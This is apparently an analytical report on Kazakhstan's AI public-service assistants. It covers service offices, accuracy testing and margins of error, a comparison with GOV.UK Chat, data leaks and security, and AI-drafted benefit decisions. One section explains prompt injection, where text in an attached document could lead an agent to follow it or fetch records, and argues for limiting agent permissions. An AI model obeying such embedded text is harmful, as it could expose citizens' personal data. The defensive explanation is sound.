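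The first office opened on 4 June in Zhezkazgan, a mining city in central Kazakhstan. The Astana office, called Smart Point, has computers, eGov GPT, a terminal for ordering identity cards and passports, a classroom and a 24-hour parcel locker, as Kazpravda.kz reported in *В столице открылся ЦОН по принципу Apple Store* (2026) ("A service centre on the Apple Store principle opens in the capital").

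Masalyova (2026), in *Цифровой ЦОН нового формата открылся в Шымкенте* ("A digital service centre of a new format opens in Shymkent"), describes the fifth office, which opened in September. Visitors sit in front of large screens, without the usual queues. She writes that they can apply for an identity card or passport at the terminal in a few minutes.

The offices may have no queues partly because they have few visitors. By 11 August the first four offices had served more than 4,000 people, according to primeminister.kz. The Zhezkazgan office had been open for 68 days by then, and the Turkestan and Astana offices for at least 39 days each. Even leaving out the days the fourth office, in Satpayev, was open, this comes to fewer than 30 people per office per day. That is not many for a city service centre, although new offices need time to become known.

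On 17 November the ministry reported nine offices, the latest in Taraz, according to Ahn. Bektenov had ordered the conversion in every region by the end of 2026. Kazakhstan has 17 regions and three cities with the same status. Two of the offices, in Zhezkazgan and Satpayev, are in the same region, so the nine cover at most eight of the 20. In October four had offices and Madiyev said that funding was settled in ten more, leaving six without settled funding less than three months before the deadline. If Bektenov meant every centre in each region rather than just one, the government is even further behind.

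### The fall in visits to the old centres

Officials often say that visits to Public Service Centres have fallen by 30 per cent, but sources differ on what fell. Birbayeva says visits were down 30 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the first half of 2025. Primeminister.kz's account of Madiyev's report gives a 30 per cent fall in applications to the centres' operators. The two numbers would normally differ, because a person who uses a terminal at a centre counts as a visitor but does not apply to an operator.

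In either form, eGov GPT can explain very little of the fall. Kupbayeva reports that Madiyev told reporters in the spring that visits had dropped by more than 30 per cent in the first quarter, before the assistant opened. If that figure and the 30 per cent fall for the half-year are both right, the fall did not speed up in the second quarter, when the assistant launched.

The number of services delivered in the chat is also too small to explain the fall. According to El.kz, people received more than 8 million services in 2024, though it is unclear whether this covers the whole centres or only their self-service areas. If the 2025 total was 13 per cent lower, as Madiyev's figure for visitors suggests, a 30 per cent fall over half a year would mean roughly a million fewer services, or more if the 8 million covers only part of the centres. Even if each of the 20,000 services in the chat replaced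 a visit, they would account for about 2 per cent of the fall.

The decline also began well before 2026. El.kz reports a 45.7 per cent drop in services received in 2024, which it attributes to banking apps, eGov and the 1414 telephone line. For 2026, primeminister.kz attributes the decline to popular services moving online, namely first-time vehicle registration, property passports, residence registration and electronic signatures.

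Some of these changes left people no choice but to go online. On 13 April the centres stopped handling work permits for labour migrants, who now have to apply online, according to eGov.kz. From 1 June the state also issues technical passports for property only online, according to eGov.kz's *Starting from June 1, technical passports and cadastral passports for real estate* (2026). Applicants used to visit a centre to pay and to collect the document, so most of them probably welcome the change. But when a centre stops offering a service, visits fall whether or not people find the online version easier, so the number of visits doesn't show how many people applied easily and how many needed help.

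Madiyev expected visits to be down at least 50 per cent by the end of the year. If he meant the total for 2026, visits would have to fall by about 70 per cent in the second half of the year after a 30 per cent fall in the first. That would be very hard without making many more services online-only.

### People without smartphones or digital skills

The new offices could help people who don't own a smartphone, because they can use the terminals there and a consultant is nearby. Many people also find it easier to speak to eGov GPT than to find a service in a menu. Visitors still have to prove who they are, and someone without a phone can't receive a one-time code by text message. A face check at the terminal could solve this, but officials have not explained which identification methods the terminals accept.

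Orazaly, a reader of *The Astana Times*, points out in *Digital Government Should Not Leave People Behind* (2026) that a person may use WhatsApp and YouTube every day and still not know how to use an electronic signature or what information an application requires. A chat can help with the application, but a user whose signature has expired may first have to go through the unfamiliar process of renewing it.

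Training reaches few of the people who need it. The state corporation that runs the centres taught digital skills to more than 18,000 rural residents in 2026, according to Orazaly. Kazakhstan's rural population is over 7 million, so that is about one person in 400. Training is also more useful to a small trader who files something every month than to a pensioner who needs one certificate every few years and will have forgotten the lesson by the next time. It would be kinder and probably cheaper to have a member of staff request the certificate for the pensioner.

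According to Zholbarysqyzy's *Kazakhstan's Public Service Centres Go Digital*, Konyashkin has said that the offices will stay open for people who need personal help, but the article describes this assurance as applying to offices in cities. Pokidaev notes that the government has not said how many staff will remain. The 20 per cent of floor space for personal help in a converted office may be enough if most visitors manage alone, but it will be too small if the confident users all stay at home and most remaining visitors need help.

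Poor connections are another problem in villages. Officials found 80 places with an unstable mobile signal in Karaganda Region alone and had fixed 28 of them by March, according to the Karaganda release. The 1414 line is a good alternative for such places, since it works from any telephone. Orazaly proposes that every major digital service keep a simple alternative for people who can't use it without help, and that the government measure how many people use a service successfully. Both proposals are sensible, and the second would also provide the missing success rate for eGov GPT.

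### The claim of global leadership

In May Baimen of NITEC said in Marabai's sponsored Euronews article that AlemGPT makes Kazakhstan "a global frontrunner extending well beyond Central Asia". The claim is weaker than it sounds, because Baimen called Kazakhstan's level of implementation "above average" in the same statement, and officials conceded in the article that Singapore and Estonia already had similar systems. Baimen based the claim on the scale of the country's own digital infrastructure, which does not show what the assistant can do for citizens.

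It is fairer to compare assistants by which services they can complete and how long they have been able to do so. Ukraine's digital ministry opened Diia.AI for public testing in September 2025, seven months before eGov GPT, so Kazakhstan was not first. Diia.AI started with one service, the income certificate, and the ministry presented it as the world's first national AI agent to deliver public services. Its mobile version also covers residency certificates and traffic fines. Kazakhstan may well offer more services, but the comparison is hard to take further without a list of its 50.

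Kazakhstan and Ukraine had already opened their national AI assistants by November 2026, when Russia's digital ministry was still working on a prototype. Sukhorukov (2026) nevertheless suggests in *Минцифры работает над прототипом национального ИИ-ассистента* ("The digital ministry is working on a prototype of a national AI assistant") that Russia could be the first country to introduce such a system. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said on 27 November that Gosuslugi, the country's public services portal, could become a national agent because the state already knows a lot about its users, as Kommersant reported in *Шадаев допустил преобразование «Госуслуг» в национального ИИ-агента* (2026) ("Shadayev says Gosuslugi could become a national AI agent").

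On this evidence, Kazakhstan is one of the earlier countries to offer such an assistant, and perhaps one of the more ambitious. Calling it a "global frontrunner" would require figures on completed requests that can be compared across countries.

Kazakhstan's position in the United Nations E-Government Survey is a better-supported achievement. The survey ranks 193 states on their online services, telecommunications and people's capacity to use them. Kazakhstan was 24th in 2024, with a score of 0.9009 out of 1, and tenth for online services alone. This put it in the "very high" group, which the UN divides into several classes. In the 2026 edition, according to Ahn, it rose to 16th and entered the highest class for the first time. The ranking reflects twenty years of work on eGov much more than a few months of eGov GPT, and it does not measure whether a chat assistant chooses the right service.

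### Plans for export

Mun's slides list Tajikistan, Togo and Sierra Leone as export destinations for Kazakhstan's digital government systems. Since December 2023, Kazakhstan has signed agreements to transfer parts of eGov, including Smart Bridge and Smart Data Ukimet, to all three countries. Ahn explains that the transfers are grants through the state aid agency KazAID. They are evidence that other governments want the systems, but not that any would pay for them.

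Officials also hope for sales abroad. Kazakhstan's exports of IT services rose by 65 per cent in 2025 to nearly €1 billion, according to Marabai. Officials expect them to exceed €4 billion by 2029, with technology for governments as a leading source of growth. Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice-president for digital and AI, sees an opportunity for Kazakhstan to export digital services and AI products.

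No agreement to export eGov GPT is known, and the assistant would be much harder to transfer than a data catalogue. It depends on Kazakhstan's registers, identity checks and forms, and a new country would have to connect its own. Countries that have already received Smart Bridge would find this easier because they would have a way to connect their databases. Sierra Leone could use the English version that Konyashkin has mentioned, but people there also speak Krio, Mende and Temne. Togo would need French. Ahn argues that Kazakhstan should first test the assistant properly in Kazakh and Russian and publish the results, which would also help foreign buyers judge it better than a ranking would.

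## What the accuracy tests show

Officials have published accuracy figures for eGov AI, the older assistant that answers questions about public services. There is no known published test of eGov GPT in English or Russian, although the ministry may well have tested it internally.

The eGov AI figures come from the December 2025 slides on the National AI Platform, which also include one for Tax Helper.

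| Assistant | Test | Questions | Testers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eGov AI | Initial level | Not given | Not given | 48.2% |
| eGov AI | Second round | Not given | Not given | 71.7% |
| eGov AI | Third round | Not given | Not given | 75.3% |
| eGov AI | Manual test | Not given | Staff of "НАО" | 86% |
| eGov AI in Kazakh | Manual test | 2,475 | Staff of "НАО" | 84% |
| Tax Helper | Not described | Not given | Not given | 60% |

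"НАО" is a Russian abbreviation for a non-profit joint-stock company. The company isn't named here, but it is almost certainly the state corporation that runs the Public Service Centres, which appears elsewhere in the slides as "НАО ГК". Its staff know the procedures well and can spot a wrong answer quickly. They may be worse at inventing realistic questions, because a clerk who registers addresses knows what the service is called, while a first-time user might just type "I've moved, what now?"

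Over the first three rounds, the share of wrong answers fell from just over half to about a quarter. This is a large improvement if the rounds were equally difficult. Astana Hub quotes Mun as putting the assistant's accuracy at 75 per cent in 2025, which matches the third round. Training the assistant further on the weak areas that service-centre staff found was a sensible way to improve it, but if a later round repeated questions used in that training, the score could rise without any improvement on new questions. It is not public whether each round used new questions.

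The rise from 75.3 to 86 per cent is harder to interpret because the slides describe only the 86 per cent as the result of manual testing. Software may have graded the earlier rounds, so the assistant may have improved, or the human graders may have been more lenient than the software. The slides give no accuracy figure for the version of eGov AI built into GPT.

### What counted as a correct answer

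The slides contain no scoring rules, and the rules can change a result a lot. Suppose a resident asks which documents she needs to replace a lost identity card and how much it costs, and the assistant lists the right documents but gives last year's fee. A strict grader would mark the answer wrong, a lenient one would mark it right, and a third might give half a point. If 80 answers in 100 are completely right, 10 are partly right like this one and 10 are completely wrong, the assistant scores 80 per cent with the strict grader, 90 with the lenient one and 85 with the one who gives half points.

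Graders also need a rule for questions the assistant declines to answer. An assistant can score well by answering only easy questions if graders leave these out, but developers have a reason to make it guess if graders count them all as errors.

Every error lowers the accuracy score by the same amount, however serious it is. A wrong answer about opening hours is a nuisance, but wrongly telling someone that they don't qualify for a benefit does far more harm, because they may never apply and so never find out. eGov AI answered more than two million requests in the first quarter of 2026. At 86 per cent accuracy, about 280,000 of those answers would be wrong, if users' questions were as hard as the testers'. Even a rough estimate of how many were serious would be useful.

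Tax Helper's 60 per cent is by far the lowest of the recent results. It is unclear from the slide whether the figure comes from the 1,196 user reviews. If it does, it mostly measures whether users thought the answers were right, and people who need help with the tax code can't easily tell. Some may also have marked down a correct answer because they didn't like the tax. If specialists graded the answers, the result is more worrying, because two in five were wrong. The specialists would also have had to decide which tax code a correct answer should follow, because Kazakhstan was changing codes. No newer figure is known.

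### The margin of error for 84 per cent

The test in Kazakh is the only one with a published number of questions, so it is the only one for which the sampling error can be worked out. Sampling error is the part of the uncertainty that comes from testing some questions instead of all the questions people might ask. For 84 per cent of 2,475 questions, the standard error is

√(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 2,475) ≈ 0.0074

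Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, so the range is 82.6 to 85.4 per cent. If testers drew many random samples of this size and calculated a range from each, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the assistant's true accuracy.

This range is narrow, but the formula assumes that the testers drew the questions at random and independently. Suppose they had instead written 99 questions in 25 wordings each, which also makes 2,475. If the assistant always got either all or none of a question's wordings right, the test would provide only 99 independent results, and the margin would be about ±7 points.

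The calculation also can't detect a biased choice of questions. Suppose the assistant answers 90 per cent of easy questions correctly and 60 per cent of hard ones. If four in five test questions are easy, it scores

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent

If only half of the questions people ask are easy, the assistant's accuracy in use is 75 per cent, far below the range of 82.6 to 85.4. Testing it on ten times as many questions of the same kind would shrink the margin to about ±0.5 points, but the range would still be centred on 84 per cent.

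The bias could also go the other way. If the 2,475 questions came from staff who were looking for weak areas, they were probably harder than usual, and the assistant would score above 84 per cent on the public's questions. The best remedy is to draw questions at random from the many requests people have sent to eGov AI, after removing personal details.

### Why 84 and 86 per cent do not compare Kazakh with Russian

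The two manual tests do not show that eGov AI is almost as good in Kazakh as in Russian. The slides do not give the language of the general test, which may have included Kazakh questions. The questions may also have differed in difficulty, and the graders in strictness. The tests may even have covered different versions of the assistant, since eGov AI in Kazakh has its own slide, with its own purpose and results.

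The size of the general test is also unknown. Even if it also had 2,475 questions, the margin of error on the difference between the two results would be about ±2 points, as large as the difference. With 500 questions, the margin would be about ±3.4 points.

The real gap between the languages could therefore be larger than two points, or there could be none. Language models have tended to score slightly lower in Kazakh on exam questions, so weaker performance in Kazakh would not be surprising, but these two figures are no evidence either way.

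### From answers to applications

All of these tests graded answers, but Tastanova quotes Madiyev as saying that eGov GPT also prepares applications and follows them through to completion. An assistant that answers questions well may still get applications wrong, because errors at separate steps add up. For example, it could explain the school transfer procedure correctly and be marked right, but then apply for the wrong child.

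But eGov GPT may also score above 84 or 86 per cent. It handles only some of the services in the catalogue, while people could ask eGov AI about any of them. A form can reject an impossible date, but a free-text explanation has no such check. Language models have also improved since 2025.

### Ahn's proposed test

In his November 2026 article, Ahn proposes a test that would follow each request to its outcome. For every service in eGov GPT, native speakers would write the same realistic scenarios in Kazakh and in Russian. Several testers would then type and speak each scenario to the assistant from dedicated accounts, both in eGov Mobile and at terminals in several of the new digital offices. Requests that mix the two languages would form a separate group. Using official procedures as the answer key, the testers would record whether the assistant guided the user correctly and whether it brought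 in a consultant when it should have.

The matched scenarios are the best part of the proposal. If the assistant handles a lost identity card in Russian but fails with the same case in Kazakh, the difficulty of the case can't be the reason. Using several testers is also wise, because speech recognition may work better for some accents than others.

The table shows invented results for a small version of such a test. A tester puts each of four scenarios to the assistant four times, for a total of 16 trials.

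| Scenario | Correct result | Kazakh, typed | Kazakh, spoken | Russian, typed | Russian, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man needs to register his new address | Application with the new address | Correct | Needless handover | Correct | Correct |
| A mother wants to move her younger son to another school | Transfer application for that son | Correct | Enrolment form, not submitted | Correct | Application for the older son, submitted |
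| A woman asks how long a replacement identity card takes | An answer and no application | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A daughter wants to replace her father's lost card but has no authority to act for him | Handover to a consultant | Correct | Correct | Application for the daughter's own card, submitted | Correct |

The assistant gets six of eight trials right in both Kazakh and Russian, an accuracy of 75 per cent in each language. But the two Kazakh failures wasted some of the user's time, while both Russian failures sent a wrong application to an agency. A useful report would count these two kinds of failure separately. It would also score typed and spoken requests separately, since both Kazakh failures here involved spoken requests.

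In the last scenario the assistant should hand the visitor over to a consultant, and it does so in three of four trials. It also does so once in the other 12 trials, where it has no reason to. Testers have to report both numbers, because an assistant that sent every visitor to a consultant would be useless but would still have a perfect record on the cases that need one.

Sixteen trials are enough to show how the scoring works but far too few to compare the languages. With six correct results out of eight, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 97 per cent. Four scenarios for each of 50 services would give 200 matched pairs for typed requests. Suppose the assistant then got 170 right in Russian (85 per cent) and 156 in Kazakh (78 per cent). In 24 pairs it succeeded only in Russian, and in 10 only in Kazakh. The difference is 14 pairs, or 7 percentage points, and its margin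 of error is

1.96 × √(24 + 10 − 14² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.056

or ±5.6 points, so the test would provide reasonable evidence that the assistant was weaker in Kazakh for cases like these. With 200 unrelated scenarios in each language, the margin would be ±7.6 points, and the same difference could easily be chance. Matching the scenarios therefore makes the test more precise as well as fairer.

Following requests through to their outcome will be the hardest part to organise. A test account needs realistic details, such as two sons at school and an old address, and a test application for a school transfer might take a place that a real child needs. Testers could submit harmless requests, such as requests for certificates, in the live system and the rest in a copy of the agency's system.

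Official procedures are a good standard for checking whether AlemGPT identifies the service a person needs and the documents it requires. They are less helpful for judging handovers, because there are no public rules for them. The scenario writers would have to decide how to judge handovers before the test starts, or testers might excuse a bad one after seeing it. The results would also be more convincing if neither the ministry nor NITEC chose the scenarios or graded the outcomes.

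### How Britain evaluated GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the guidance on the British government's website. It finds relevant pages, and a language model writes an answer from them with links to the sources. It is closer to eGov AI than to eGov GPT, since it "does not make decisions or take actions on behalf of users", according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds the assistant, has published much more about testing the assistant than Kazakhstan has about testing eGov AI.

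GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (March 2026) gives the latest detailed results. Accuracy across all topics had risen from 76 per cent in the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. The identity-card answer with last year's fee would therefore fail. Many "inaccurate" answers addressed only part of the user's question.

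GDS also reports that the assistant answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. In an earlier pilot, some users got no answer because the assistant couldn't confidently handle their phrasing, so GDS had it ask for clarification. GDS does not specify whether the 90 per cent accuracy figure covers only questions that received an answer. If it does, then of every 100 questions within scope, about 79 got an accurate answer, nine got an inaccurate one and 12 got none. Nobody has published an answer rate for eGov AI, so the same calculation isn't possible there.

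Members of the public asked the questions in both pilots. In the first, on the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and evaluators scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 that were within scope. Using real questions greatly reduces the risk that staff choose convenient ones, but some selection bias remains because the people in the app pilot had agreed to try test software on an iPhone and were probably more comfortable with technology than most.

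Some other results rest on much less evidence. GDS reports that 73 per cent of surveyed app users found the assistant useful and 64 per cent were satisfied. Its list of methods for the app study includes only 45 survey responses, and the percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45. If the percentages come from those responses, the margin of error for the 73 per cent is about ±13 points, not counting any bias from who chose to respond.

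Accuracy is only one of six criteria in GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Developers also check, for example, whether an answer includes all the necessary details and follows the guidance that the system retrieved. They use automated tests to compare versions of the assistant, and experts read conversations to find problems the tests miss. After release, software monitors live answers and flags possible problems for people to review. The automated tests partly rely on another language model as a judge, which is cheap and fast but can make mistakes, so expert review is an important check on the scores.

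Only part of this evaluation is public. GDS has test sets that pair users' questions with ideal answers, but according to DSIT's record they were not publicly available in October 2025. GDS also writes that the assistant scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but does not give the scores. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the assessment included "independent evaluation", but did not name the evaluators. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the safeguards. In describing the accuracy tests, GDS mentions its own staff and experts from other departments, so the 90 per cent figure is still the government's assessment of its own product.

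The figure was also several months old by the end of 2026. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), published when the assistant officially launched in May, reported the same level of performance as in the recent pilot. Users had asked more than 15,000 questions since a quiet release in March. Neither this post nor GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published in August, gave a new percentage. The August post says the app warns new users that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the linked sources. This is reasonable protection when the assistant answers a question, but opening a link doesn't let a user check a submitted application.

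GOV.UK Chat's score of 90 per cent does not show that it is better than eGov AI, which scored 86 per cent, because the questions and probably the grading rules were different. The British evaluation is useful mainly as an example of what to publish, such as who asked the questions and what counted as accurate. It does not show how to test handovers, because in March the assistant could not transfer users to an adviser, although some had asked for one. GDS was only experimenting with AI that acts for users, so a public test of eGov GPT under Ahn's plan would have to measure completed applications and handovers without a British example.

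## Personal data and security

To complete an application, an assistant needs the user's personal records. For a school transfer, it needs the parent's identity, a record of their children, the family's address and the child's current school. For a benefit, it may also need information about income, employment, disability and other members of the household.

Since an update in August 2025, the personal profile in eGov Mobile has shown information about family, health, employment, fines and property in one place, according to eGov.kz. Officials also combine such records in the Digital Family Card, a tool for finding families who may qualify for help. It draws on 20 state databases and covers more than 6.5 million families, according to Mun's slides. It uses about 100 indicators to identify problems such as low pay, poor health, unsupervised children and trouble with the law.

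Pokidaev reports that the government also planned to use AI from October 2026 to find potential recipients of social assistance, collect the information for their applications and draft the decisions. It is unclear whether eGov GPT will be involved, but the "universal" assistant Madiyev wants would eventually need records this sensitive.

### How one entrance changes the harm

A fault in an assistant that serves 50 procedures could expose many kinds of records at once, depending on its permissions, whereas a fault in a school system run separately by its own agency exposes school records.

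A thief who steals one user's login sees one person's records. This risk is older than the chat, because an eGov account already opened all of them, though a chat makes them easier to find for someone who doesn't know the menus. A programming error that mixes up two conversations would be worse. Suppose it happened once in 10,000 uses. The 150,000 uses reported by August would include about 15 cases, but a chat that handled 50 million services a year would produce about 5,000. (The error rate is invented.)

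The worst case is that someone steals the assistant's own access to the registers. If the assistant has standing permission to read all the data its services might need, the thief could copy the records of millions of people without logging in as any of them.

The conversations are also a new kind of personal record because they can include details that official forms don't collect. For example, a woman asking about a benefit may write that her husband drinks and she is leaving him, while the benefit form has only a box for marital status. There is no known public rule on how long eGov GPT keeps conversations or who may read them.

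### What the protections cover

Officials cite four main protections. Mun's slides mention the closed government network, and Konyashkin has described the ban on officials using AI models that process data abroad. The December 2025 platform slides list the other two, logs and minimal use of personal data, among the requirements of the new AI law. No published test shows how well eGov GPT meets these two requirements.

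| Protection | Threat it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Closed government network | Outsiders who try to reach the platform from the internet | An employee who misuses authorised access, or a thief with that employee's password |
| Processing inside Kazakhstan | A foreign company or government obtaining the data | Theft and misuse inside the country |
| Less use of personal data | Large losses from a single theft | Misuse of the records a service really needs |
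| Logs of every operation | Misuse that nobody can trace | Damage done before anyone reads the log |

The closed network also can't cover the whole route to a public assistant, because people write to it from their own phones.

The emphasis on domestic processing responds to the real problem of officials sending citizens' personal data, including identification numbers and health records, over foreign platforms. In August 2025 President Tokayev ordered officials to move such messages to Aitu, a domestic app, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kazakhstan to shift all state comms with personal data to domestic app* (2025). But an official can forward a health record to the wrong person as easily on Aitu as on a foreign platform.

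In January 2026 Bektenov told the AI ministry to finish moving government systems to a new state data centre by the end of March. According to primeminister.kz, this would better protect citizens' data. The centre is rated Tier III, which means that staff can repair its power and cooling equipment without shutting it down, but the rating does not assess protection against data theft.

Primeminister.kz's *Kazakhstan to Strengthen Protection of Citizens' Personal Data* describes a further proposal by Madiyev to mask and hash personal data and to prohibit extracting data from state databases except where the law specifically allows it. The limit on extraction is probably the most useful part, because an employee who can look up only one record at a time can do much less damage than one who can download a whole table.

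Hashing is weaker than it sounds when the original is an identification number. Kazakhstan's numbers have 12 digits, but these consist of a date of birth, a digit for century and sex, a four-digit serial number and a check digit. For everyone born in the past 100 years, the number of possibilities is about

36,500 × 2 × 10,000 = 730 million

A modern graphics processor can hash all of them in seconds and compare the results with a stolen table. Developers can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash. Mun's slides name the hash function that Smart Data Ukimet uses but do not mention a key.

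### The audits and the 2025 leak

At the January 2026 meeting where he presented AlemGPT, Madiyev reported that audits had found frequent violations of information security requirements in government bodies. He reminded the heads of these bodies that they are personally responsible for leaks of citizens' data, according to Kazakhstan Today. The published summary does not include the number of violations or any examples, so they could be anything from weak passwords to open databases. At least one important system, the school platform OQU, went into use without the security test it needed, which is scheduled for 2029.

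The largest known leak had come to light seven months earlier. In June 2025, more than 16.3 million records became publicly accessible, according to Olzhas Satiev, head of the cybersecurity company TSARKA (cited in The Times of Central Asia, *Personal Data of 16 Million Kazakh Citizens Leaked*, 2025). The records included names, dates of birth, identification numbers, addresses, phone numbers and ethnicity. Kazakhstan has about 20 million people, so the leak covered roughly four in five of them if nobody appears twice.

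The official explanation changed. The digital ministry first said that the leaked data might have come from private systems, as Orda.kz reported in *Kazakhstan Probes Massive Data Leak Involving 16 Million Citizens*. The ministry then inspected government systems with the National Security Committee and the State Technical Service. The ministry's Information Security Committee told The Astana Times, for *What We Know about Data Leak Affecting 16 Million Kazakh Citizens*, that the inspectors had found no breach of government systems. The committee said that the data dated from 2022 and came from earlier leaks, and that some of it came from "users with access to the systems as part of their official duties".

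"No breach" therefore seems to mean only that no outsider broke in. If employees copied records they had permission to see, the closed network could not have stopped them.

The Health Ministry said that some of the leaked records might have come from medical organisations, and the digital ministry later said that passwords might have been shared or stolen, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Examines Data Leak Claim Involving 15 Million People* (2026). The journalist Mikhail Kozachkov alleged that a state centre under the Labour Ministry had long given privileged access to citizens' data, the same outlet reported. Nobody has publicly proved that the centre was connected to the leak.

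Bektenov confirmed the leak and said a criminal case was open, according to Tengrinews' *Data leak of 16 million Kazakh citizens*. The National Security Committee is handling the case as unlawful acquisition of information, Tengrinews reported in *NSC is investigating the data leak of 16 million Kazakh citizens*. In April 2026 the committee said it was still investigating and gave no details.

The financial penalties are small for a leak of this size. Since March 2025 the maximum administrative fine has been about 7.9 million tenge (US$14,500), which is less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 16.3 million records. Konyashkin has promised "zero tolerance" and a maximum fine two and a half times as high, according to primeminister.kz's *Digitization of the Register of Government Functions Is Underway in Kazakhstan*. That would still be only about a fifth of a cent per record. The government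 also proposes criminal liability for mass leaks, which might deter careless managers more than fines do.

Madiyev's plan would require organisations to tell citizens when their data leaks, although The Astana Times lists the same obligation among the provisions of a law from December 2023. Either the earlier rule had gaps or organisations were not following it.

### Incidents in 2026

In June 2026 police seized a database from employees of a debt collection agency in Zhetysu Region. It contained information on nearly 16 million people. It could be a copy of the 2025 data, which is similar in size, but investigators have not said so.

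Two months later, a seller on the dark web offered data on 15 million people for half a bitcoin, about US$32,000, and claimed to have hacked eGov. The news came from Mash, a Russian Telegram channel. Radio Azattyq describes the channel as linked to Russia's security agencies in *Хакеры заявили об утечке данных 15 млн казахстанцев* ("Hackers claim a leak of 15 million Kazakhstanis' data"). Orda.kz's *Possible Leak of 15 Million Kazakhstanis' Data Under Investigation* reports that the Interior Ministry and TSARKA began checking the claim and that some specialists thought the price unusually high.

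The AI ministry obtained the archive and called the report of a hack unreliable, according to Life.ru's *В Казахстане опровергли утечку данных 15 млн граждан из системы eGov* (2026) ("Kazakhstan denies leak of 15 million citizens' data from eGov"). It had already said that eGov does not store passport scans in the form the seller described.

The size of the file also casts doubt on the seller's claims. The advertised file had 47 million rows in 2.7 gigabytes, or about 57 bytes per row, which is enough for a name and a phone number. A readable document scan takes up at least 100,000 bytes. Compression would make room for more text, but not for scans of millions of passports. The file may still contain real personal data from older leaks, which the ministry's denial of a hack does not rule out.

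No evidence connects any of these incidents to AlemGPT or eGov GPT. The 2025 leak came before both, and the seller in August named eGov in general.

An outsider who finds a flaw in eGov has little financial reason to report it. Kazakhstan lets independent researchers look for vulnerabilities in government systems, but in August 2024 Ruslan Abdikalikov, chairman of the Information Security Committee, said they did this without pay. A modest reward would cost little compared with another leak.

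### How people can see or refuse access

The Digital Code requires systems that request a person's data to notify that person. From 12 July 2026, eGov accounts were supposed to show in real time which government body had requested a user's information, according to *Ak Zhaiyk*'s June report *Кто смотрел мои данные?* ("Who looked at my data?"). Users would also get alerts by text message, email or in the app. It is unclear whether the feature launched on time.

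Such a list could reveal misuse, depending on how detailed it is. If a woman's former husband works at an agency and looks up her new address, she may see only the agency's name and assume the request was routine. Naming the service behind each request would help her notice that she never applied for that service.

The same update was supposed to let people cancel an electronic signature immediately from their accounts. Fraudsters have used stolen signatures to take out large loans in other people's names. The December 2023 law also lets people use eGov to block bank loans in their names. Both measures make leaked data less useful to thieves.

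Kazakhstan's law on personal data, in force since 2013, normally requires a person's consent before an organisation collects or uses their data. eGov Mobile keeps a history of the consents each user has given. Police, courts and the state statistics service can use personal data for their work without consent, and other laws add further exceptions.

Refusing consent has limited effect on the state, because its registers hold people's data whether or not they choose to use the chat. A parent could stop the assistant from fetching an address, but the school application would probably go no further. An official at a Public Service Centre would have to consult the same register, because the Code makes it the source for everyone.

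### Agents that follow the wrong text

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. If a letter attached to a petition contained instructions for the AI, the agent might follow them instead of summarising the letter. Developers can train models to resist this and filter suspicious text, but no known method stops every attempt.

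It is safer to assume that an agent will sometimes be misled and to limit what it can do when that happens. If the gateway gives a school transfer agent no access to tax records, a misleading document can't make the agent fetch them.

User confirmation lets a parent reject an application that a misled agent has prepared. It doesn't help if the agent only reads a record and passes it on, because the parent is never asked to confirm anything. Permissions therefore have to limit what an agent can read. No such attack on eGov GPT is publicly known.

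### Concerns about state monitoring

Orda.kz reported that a Telegram bot gave anyone free access to citizens' personal data, including Madiyev's. Reacting to the bot, Murat Abenov, a member of the lower house of parliament, warned that "uncontrolled digitalization is more a threat than a blessing". The state's own use of data it holds lawfully is a more difficult concern. If one assistant handles every request, its records could show who complained about an official, who lost a job and who asked for legal advice.

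The government already uses AI to follow the public mood. Besides the agent that merges regional reports on the political situation, the December slides describe one that sorts petitions, messages to the iKomek city helpline and news stories to identify "key topics" and "moods". The slides do not show it tracking individuals, and a ministry has good reason to check whether complaints about heating are rising in one district. But petitions carry names, so only rules and permissions prevent officials from using the same tools to find the people who complain most.

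The government relies mainly on legal protections. Article 21 of the new Constitution guarantees privacy and protects personal data from unlawful collection and use, including by digital means. Konyashkin has also said that digital transformation must not undermine citizens' security. These commitments are useful against leaks and rogue employees, but they offer less protection against monitoring that the law allows, because Article 21 leaves other laws to define what is unlawful.

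The new list of data requests could be a better answer if it includes requests from the police and the National Security Committee, but *Ak Zhaiyk* mentions only "state bodies". Supervision is another weak point, because in 2025 the digital ministry was responsible for both expanding online services and enforcing the personal data law, including handling citizens' complaints. If its successor, the AI ministry, has kept both roles, someone who suspects that eGov GPT has misused their data must complain to the ministry that launched it.

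## Official decisions, the law and responsibility for errors

eGov GPT can find and fill in the form when a mother applies for a benefit, but a government body still decides whether she gets the money. In 2026 Kazakhstan's Labour Ministry also began using AI to propose what that decision should be.

Citizens are less able to catch errors when an AI system advises an official than when it helps them apply. If eGov GPT enters the wrong income, the mother can see the figure before she confirms the application. If a benefits system wrongly advises an official that her family is not poor enough to qualify, she may never see that advice.

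### Drafting decisions on benefits

The ministry's system, the Unified Digital Platform for Social Protection Measures, is separate from eGov GPT, although ministers presented both at the government meeting of 11 August. According to primeminister.kz's *AI Increases Objectivity and Speed in Provision of Social Services* (2026), labour minister Askarbek Yertayev said that a person submits one application and the platform collects the supporting information from state databases. He said that for some payments, the platform identifies possible recipients from the records without an application and drafts an award, and a local government body makes the final decision.

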